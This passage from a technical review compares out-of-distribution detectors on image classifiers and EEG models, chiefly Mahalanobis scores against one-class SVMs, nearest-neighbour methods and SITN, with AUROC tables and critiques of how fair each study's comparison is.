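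They suggest running one detector per part and flagging a scan if any detector flags it. With thresholds tuned on both kinds of novel scan, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on familiar and novel scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for an optimized weighted sum like that of Lee and colleagues. Someone without novel scans could set each threshold on familiar data, but the four detectors' false alarms would add up.

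Rippel and colleagues also found that very early layers work poorly for detecting industrial defects. Of the nine levels of EfficientNet-B4, the first gave a Mahalanobis AUROC of 60.3%, the fifth 82.1%, the seventh 96.7% and the last 93.1%. They note that this agrees with earlier work by Andrews and colleagues, who fitted one-class SVMs to VGG features of X-rayed containers. Rippel and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet rather than on the familiar products, so its training did not teach the last layers to discard the differences between sound and defective products.

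### Combining two depths

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) joins features from the second and fourth stages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A learned layer reduces the 640 features to 512, and the detector scales the resulting vector to unit length and computes its class-conditional Mahalanobis score. A small network then combines this score with the cosine similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax output. The network trains on familiar images, random noise and 5,000 house-number images from SVHN.

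The best version averaged 94.8% over SVHN, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and noise, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score averaged 67.9%. Little of that gap is due to the second layer. The ordinary score used a different network, with an accuracy of 87.1% compared with 93.1% for the best version's network, and had neither the unit-length scaling nor the additional inputs.

Ray's own ablation better isolates the effect of the second layer. The single-layer version reached 92.7% and the default version 93.7%, so the second layer probably contributed about 1 point. However, a 1-point difference between single runs could be chance, since the default version's average had a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five training runs. Ray instead compares the single-layer version with the best version, which also differs by omitting CenterLoss, a training term that pulls features towards their class centers.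 Removing the SVHN images from the small network's training made almost no difference (93.8%).

Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, joined the features of several blocks without a learned layer. They tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN and CIFAR-100 as novel data. Joining the features improved the local outlier factor in all six tests, in one case from 76.1% to 92.7%. It improved the Mahalanobis score in three tests and worsened it in the other three, in one case from 90.3% to 84.8%. This may be because their Mahalanobis score requires a full covariance estimate for each class, which becomes harder as the vectors get longer.

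### Both detectors on the same network

Few studies make a fair comparison of the two detectors, which would require fitting both to the same layer, giving both the same access to labels and novel examples, and reporting the SVM's settings.

Abdelzad and colleagues report the most numbers. The table shows AUROCs for VGG-16 without input perturbation, and its last column gives the results from Wang and colleagues' rerun.

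| Familiar | Novel | Mahalanobis, end of network | SVM, chosen early layer | Early-layer SVM, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.5% | 95.9% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.7% | 98.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 87.6% | 97.3% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 79.1% | 91.1% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 80.1% | 95.4% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.0% | 92.5% | 78.4% |

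The SVM outperformed the Mahalanobis score on all six tests in the original paper, but the comparison is unfair because the detectors used different layers and only the SVM's layer was chosen with the help of novel images. However, only the Mahalanobis score used class labels. The paper reports ν but not γ. In the rerun, the SVM's results are much closer to the original Mahalanobis results, and lower on three of the six tests. That comparison is only suggestive, because the rerun used a separately trained network and different resizing, which might have lowered the Mahalanobis results as well.

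The gap is far larger on the 44-layer ResNet. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and SVHN as novel data, the Mahalanobis score reached 76.3% and the SVM 98.7%. But Lee and colleagues had reported 93.9% for the plain Mahalanobis score on the same pair of datasets with a 34-layer ResNet. The SVM paper describes its Mahalanobis baseline as working "over the logits layer". If that means the ten logits, the baseline lacked most of the information in the penultimate features.

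Roady and colleagues also include both methods in their large-scale study. Their Mahalanobis method uses a learned linear classifier to combine scores from several layers, whereas their SVM fits a single boundary that ignores the classes. This comparison therefore also does not isolate the effect of the detector.

Sohn and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They fit an RBF one-class SVM and a single Gaussian to the same self-supervised features, both without class labels, and the two did about equally well. But every experiment had only one familiar class, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers, where a kernel should help most because the features form many clusters.

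Recent work has not compared the two detectors directly. Wang and colleagues test SVMs without a Mahalanobis baseline. *COMBOOD* and two studies from 2026, one by Ray and one by Bomatter and Gouk, test Mahalanobis scores without a one-class SVM.

### Other detectors as stand-ins

Comparisons with other detectors that follow the local shape of the data give indirect evidence. Walkowiak and colleagues fitted the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis score to the same last-layer features of networks trained on CIFAR-10:

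| Network | Novel data | Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | SVHN | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| Wide ResNet | SVHN | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 90.3% | 89.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | SVHN | 85.4% | 76.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 86.9% | 85.0% |

The Mahalanobis score did better than the local method on two networks and worse on the third. Summarizing each class with a Gaussian therefore did not consistently hurt detection, even though the local method could fit any shape.

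*COMBOOD* combines a local and a Gaussian signal in one score. The local signal is the distance kd to the k-th nearest training example, measured on penultimate features of unit length. The Gaussian signal is the Mahalanobis distance md to a single mean, fitted without labels. It uses different features, namely the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. A power transform makes their distributions more symmetric, and the detector adds a constant C = 1 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix M to give M′. With n as the number of features, the familiarity score is

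−√n log(kd) − ½md² − ½ log det(2πM′).

The last term is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. Adding the two signals avoids having to tune a weight. The AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmarks were:

| Familiar data | Novel data | Mahalanobis part | Nearest neighbors | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
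| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near-OOD | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Far-OOD | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

The Mahalanobis part was furthest behind on near-OOD data. This would make sense if such inputs fall inside the broad ellipsoid of a single Gaussian but in a gap between training examples. However, the two parts use different features, which weakens the evidence for this explanation, and extreme values may carry little information about what an image shows. The Gaussian also ignores the classes, so a class-conditional score might miss fewer of these inputs.

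The paper states that nearest neighbors beat the Mahalanobis part on all the OpenOOD datasets, but its results include exceptions. On SVHN, the Mahalanobis part scored 99.7% with CIFAR-10 as familiar data and 98.8% with CIFAR-100, while nearest neighbors scored 92.7% and 84.2%. These exceptions help explain why the combination gains most on far-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data, the combination also lowered near-OOD performance by 1.4 points, so adding a weak signal can reduce performance.

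### A test on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They trained one network to tell normal from abnormal recordings in the TUAB dataset and another to diagnose dementia and mild cognitive impairment in the CAUEEG dataset. They created novel data by altering the test recordings to mimic mistakes that can happen in a clinic, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped channels.

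They fitted a class-conditional Mahalanobis score with a shared covariance to the penultimate features. For comparison, the table includes Signal in the Noise (SITN), which uses a separate generative model of the raw recordings to map each one back to noise, then checks whether that noise looks Gaussian. All figures are AUROCs.

| Alteration | Mahalanobis, TUAB | Mahalanobis, CAUEEG | SITN, TUAB | SITN, CAUEEG |
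|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled to 200 Hz | 65.4% | 64.0% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| All channels shuffled | 77.5% | 79.9% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Voltages measured relative to electrode Cz | 85.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 28.5% | 15.3% | 87.2% | 89.9% |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 54.1% | 51.9% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The Mahalanobis score was useful for some alterations and near chance for others. When low frequencies were weakened, it ranked most altered recordings as more familiar than real ones, and stronger filtering made this worse. The filtering did change the features, since reversing the score would give 84.7% on CAUEEG, but it moved them towards the class means. Bomatter and Gouk do not explain the failure. One possible cause is that removing low frequencies weakens the signal and shrinks the activations, as with the plain-color images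 that Müller and Hein tested.

A one-class SVM on the same features might well fail in the same way. If the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud in many dimensions, the kernel sum is highest near the middle of the cloud, so the SVM would also accept inputs that lie too close to the middle. SITN's results show that the recordings contained enough information to detect all these alterations, so the weakness lies in the classifier's features or in how the Mahalanobis score uses them. Missing the alterations would have mattered, because the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5% when Bomatter and Gouk mixed the TUAB test recordings with copies at the wrong sampling rate.
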